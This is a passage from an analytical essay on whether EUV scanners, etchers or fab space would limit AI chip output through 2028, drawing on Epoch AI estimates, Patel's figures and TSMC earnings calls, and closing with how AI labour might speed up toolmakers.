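Chipmakers can also make more AI chips by making fewer other chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world produced 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers, at the 3- to 5-nanometre generations, in 2025, and that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 percent of them. That is about 400,000 wafers. At Patel's figure of 61,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, the rest would be enough for nearly 50 gigawatts of accelerators.

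Patel said in March 2026 that phones and PCs had no more capacity to give up because Nvidia had become TSMC's largest customer. But a company can be the largest customer without using most of the wafers. Even if the AI designers' share of advanced wafers had tripled since 2025, nearly two-thirds would still have gone to other chips.

The two views are easier to reconcile if we ask how many of those wafers their buyers would give up. Epoch AI's 12 percent leaves out the ordinary processors that work alongside accelerators in data centres, and Wei says AI agents are increasing demand for those processors. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 66 percent of its revenue from high-performance computing (which includes accelerators, other processors and networking chips) and 22 percent from smartphones. If revenue is proportional to capacity, moving all of TSMC's smartphone capacity to high-performance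 computing would raise sales of high-performance computing chips by a third, and moving half would raise them by a sixth.

Phone makers are already cutting back because memory has become expensive. Patel's firm projects that annual smartphone sales will fall from about 1.1 billion to 500 or 600 million in 2027. He expects most of the fall to be in cheap and mid-range phones, many of which don't use the newest processes. The fall would therefore free up less of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity than if sales of all types of phone fell equally.

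Moving logic wafers from phones to accelerators postpones shortages of both scanners and etchers, because the two kinds of chip go through much the same steps. It doesn't help us predict which tool would run short first afterwards. In 2025 it would not even have produced many more accelerators, because the extra processors would have had to wait for high-bandwidth memory and for CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining processors and memory in one package. Epoch AI found that the four designers used over 90 percent of the world's supply of each.

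Moving memory capacity from consumer devices to AI changes the mix of tools more. Patel says consumer devices still account for more than half of memory demand, so a lot of capacity could move. However, a wafer of high-bandwidth memory holds only a quarter to a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. The fab also has to etch deep holes through the silicon and fill them with metal to connect the stacked chips, so a memory maker that switches needs more etching and deposition without a similar increase in EUV exposures.

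Chipmakers could also make AI chips on older processes, such as 7 nanometres, which doesn't require EUV. Patel said they might do so if computing became valuable enough, but that the chips would be much worse than a comparison of calculations per second suggests, because more of the data would have to travel between chips, where it moves far more slowly than within one. He said Nvidia's Blackwell chips ran some large models about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper chips at a given response speed.

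That example doesn't show that 7 nanometres would be hopeless. Patel notes that Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing process, so the improvement came from better design. Engineers could build some of those design changes into a new 7-nanometre chip, though Patel says others wouldn't fit.

Existing 7-nanometre lines could make such chips without new equipment, but these lines are fairly small. The 7-nanometre process accounted for 11 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC is already sharing capacity between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines and converting some 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre wafers.

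New 7-nanometre lines would move the shortage to process tools. Suppose a 7-nanometre wafer provided a quarter as much useful computing as a 3-nanometre wafer and needed 70 percent as many etch steps (both figures are invented). Each unit of computing would need 2.8 times as much etching as it does at 3 nanometres. The accelerators would still need EUV for their memory.

### Doubling output in two years

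Suppose AI companies wanted chipmakers to double their output of chips that need EUV in the two years to the end of 2028. If scanners got no faster, the number of EUV scanners would have to rise from about 365 to 730. Fabs would need about 365 new ones, 1.87 times the 195 that ASML plans to ship in those two years.

Faster scanners would close much of the gap. If average throughput rose by 20 percent, 608 scanners could do the work of 730. Fabs would then need 243 new ones, and the ratio would fall to 1.25. A 20 percent rise is plausible. If the 300 oldest scanners are 70 percent as fast as the 2026 models, as assumed earlier, adding ASML's newer machines would raise the average by 17 percent even without upgrades. Average throughput would have to rise by 30 percent for the planned 195 scanners to be enough.

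It is harder to test whether etchers would run short, because toolmakers don't publish how many etchers leading-edge fabs already have, or how many suitable machines they will ship in 2027 and 2028. The 65 new scanners shipped in 2026 made up about 24 percent of EUV capacity by the end of the year, allowing for the slower speed of older ones. If fabs bought etchers and scanners in balance that year, new etchers also made up about 24 percent of leading-edge etching capacity. Doubling that capacity would then take 4.2 times as many etchers as toolmakers shipped in 2026.

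How many tools etch makers could ship depends on how fast they expand. The forecasts discussed earlier imply that leading-edge fabs will buy about 33 percent more equipment in 2027, after adjusting for price rises. If etch makers kept up that pace in 2028, they would ship 3.1 times their 2026 total over the two years. If they all followed Applied Materials' plan and doubled output by 2028, with half of the increase coming in 2027, they would ship 3.5 times their 2026 total. The last column of the table assumes that fabs start with 8 percent spare etching capacity and use all of it.

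| Tool and assumption | Required ÷ available | With spare capacity used |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners, no gain in speed | 1.87 | |
| EUV scanners, 20% faster on average | 1.25 | |
| Etchers, shipments grow 33% a year | 1.37 | 1.16 |
| Etchers, shipments double by 2028 | 1.21 | 1.03 |

Both kinds of tool would run short in every case. If scanners got no faster, they would clearly be the limit. If they got 20 percent faster, either tool could be the limit, since only one of the four etcher ratios is above 1.25 but several are close to it. The etcher ratios are also sensitive to the assumption about 2026. If that year's new etchers made up only 20 percent of capacity, the two ratios without spare capacity would rise to 1.61 and 1.43, and etchers would run short before the faster scanners.

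These ratios treat all etchers as interchangeable. Public data don't allow the same test for a single step, such as the isotropic etching of 2-nanometre transistors, or for deposition of a particular film. A narrow class of process tool could therefore be the limit, even if etchers as a whole were easier to get than scanners.

Slower growth would avoid a shortage of scanners. Under the same assumptions about speed, ASML's shipments in 2027 would raise EUV capacity by about a third, which would be more than enough for a 25 percent increase in chip output. ASML says demand will exceed its supply that year, so its customers probably want to grow faster.

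### When buildings run short first

Fabs may also run out of space for new tools before any tool runs short. Patel expects this in 2026 and 2027. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built almost no new fabs for several years. When demand rose, they had to find space in existing buildings, and Micron bought a fab from a Taiwanese company that made older chips. Patel doesn't expect new memory fabs to make a meaningful difference until late 2027 or 2028.

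We can treat clean-room space as one more class in the capacity formula. A new building takes longer to supply than most tools. Epoch AI estimates that upgrading an existing fab takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months to get the equipment, while a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years from the decision to build. If demand jumped without warning, chipmakers that had already filled their buildings would run out of space before tools.

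This delay gives toolmakers time to expand, but it can also make a later shortage worse. Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026) reports that TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way in October. Its second Arizona fab was already receiving tools, and TSMC had moved the start of production there up to the third quarter of 2027. Another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, is due to start volume production in the first half of 2028. If many fabs open within a year or so of each other, toolmakers will have to equip them all at the same time.

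Some plants could still open late. TechNews' *台積電加碼投資美國，看好 AI 晶片強勁需求持續數年* (2026), citing Reuters, lists a shortage of construction workers among the challenges in Arizona, where TSMC has raised its planned investment to $265 billion. A delay there would temporarily relieve pressure on every toolmaker.

A lack of space also affects process tools more than scanners. If ASML's upgrades made the example fab's scanners 12 percent faster, the scanners would take up no more room, but the fab would need about 23 more etchers to keep up. If the building were full, the fab couldn't install those etchers even if Lam had them ready to ship, and the shortage of floor space would look like a shortage of etching capacity.

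The best evidence that tools won't be the limit comes from TSMC. On the July call, chief financial officer Wendell Huang said that TSMC worked with toolmakers well in advance and that "we do not foresee any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans". TSMC knows its own orders and delivery dates better than any outside analyst, so his statement is strong evidence that it had secured the tools it planned to install.

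However, TSMC didn't plan to meet all the demand. On the same call, Wei described the gap between demand and supply as very big. A Deutsche Bank analyst had assumed that demand for chips at 3 nanometres and below was 30 to 50 percent above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the gap was even larger. Wei declined to give a number. He also said that he did not simply add up customers' forecasts, because the customers were all too ambitious. TSMC could therefore have enough tools for its own cautious plan but too few for its customers' plans.

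By October TSMC sounded less comfortable. It said equipment supply was still tight, without saying which equipment, and expected chips to be scarcer in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*.

In mid-2026 TSMC's most pressing limits were in packaging and testing rather than wafer production. Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it was holding back customers' growth, and that some new products needed so much testing that test equipment had run short too. He said TSMC moves money to whichever tools are the bottleneck, sometimes in wafer processing and sometimes in packaging and testing. Patel considers packaging much simpler to expand than wafer production, so packaging is less likely to remain the limit through a boom of several years.

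### How an intelligence explosion would change the answer

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capabilities in which AI systems do the research that produces still better AI systems. It would probably increase demand for chips, since each accelerator could do more valuable work. It would also give toolmakers plenty of cheap, skilled labour for any job that can be done on a computer.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) make an optimistic case for physical production in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They estimate that AI could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replaced human workers. Constant AI advice to workers with cameras and sensors might double their productivity, better-run companies could add a factor of three, and people moving from office jobs to manual work could add another factor of two. Robots that built more robots might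 then double in number in about a year at first, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

The tenfold estimate is for the whole economy, and it relies mostly on bringing average workers and companies up to the level of the best. Zeiss's mirror makers and the engineers at Lam and ASML are already among the best in the world, so they have less room for that kind of gain. A small company that makes ceramic parts or gas valves may have more to learn. Process tools depend on many such suppliers, and on workers who are easier to train, so process-tool makers could benefit more.

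If the main problem is that so few people know how to make the mirrors, an AI system trained on observations of their work could still help Zeiss train more people. It could also help decide where to polish next after each measurement. But polishing, coating and remeasuring each mirror would still take time.

Epoch AI is more cautious. It estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, partly because larger projects need new data centres and then new fabs. It accepts that robots might speed up construction and that AI could improve designs, but it calls these possibilities very speculative and doesn't expect lead times to shrink enough to prevent a slowdown.

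How much AI labour would speed up a job depends on how much of the job is thinking. If thinking takes up a share *c* of the total time, and AI makes that part *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-c+c/s}$$

Suppose thinking takes up a fifth of the time needed to make and test a set of EUV mirrors. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.22 times as fast. Even if the thinking took no time, the job would be only 1.25 times as fast.

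AI could speed up the approval of a rival's etcher much more. Approval normally takes 18 months or longer after installation, including about seven and a half months for three consecutive rounds of trial wafers. If the other ten and a half months were all analysis, planning and adjusting recipes, AI that did this work ten times faster would cut the total to less than nine months. Some of that time is physical work, so the saving would be smaller. AI could also study several possible recipes at once and use fewer trial rounds.

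Faster approval would help most with process tools that now have only one approved supplier. If Tokyo Electron fell behind on an etch step, a fab might be able to start using a rival's machine within a year. A chipmaker short of EUV scanners would have no other supplier to approve. AI might help a company in China or elsewhere develop a scanner, but that company would then have to build its own supply of mirrors, light sources and stages.

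In the first few months, however, scanners could gain at least as much as process tools. AI could look for faults in machines fabs already own, predict breakdowns and schedule wafers so that scanners spent less time idle. If it raised the average speed of the EUV fleet from 120 wafers an hour to 150, capacity would grow by 25 percent, equivalent to adding about 90 average-speed scanners to the 365 now in place. Etchers would have to keep up with the extra wafers. Better scheduling and recipes could speed them up too, but the plasma would still take time to cut through the film, and engineers would have to check every faster recipe on real wafers.

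ASML could also use AI to find faults sooner during assembly and shorten the tests it is already trying to cut. That would free some clean-room cabins without a new building. AI can't shorten some reliability tests, because engineers have to run a part for weeks or months to see whether it wears out. Process-tool makers run such tests too, but they can test many copies of a cheap part at once more easily than ASML can test many complete scanners.

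Every toolmaker would need time to build new factories. AI could draw up plans and order materials faster, but concrete still takes about a month to reach its full design strength, and builders have to finish a clean room before anyone can install machines in it. Applied Materials has already built much of the space it needs for its expansion to 2028, so a supply of well-directed workers could raise its output fairly soon. ASML has less unused space until its Eindhoven campus opens, and even then it would need Zeiss to make many more mirrors. If AI labour arrived in the next few years, output of EUV scanners would probably take longer to rise than output of process tools.
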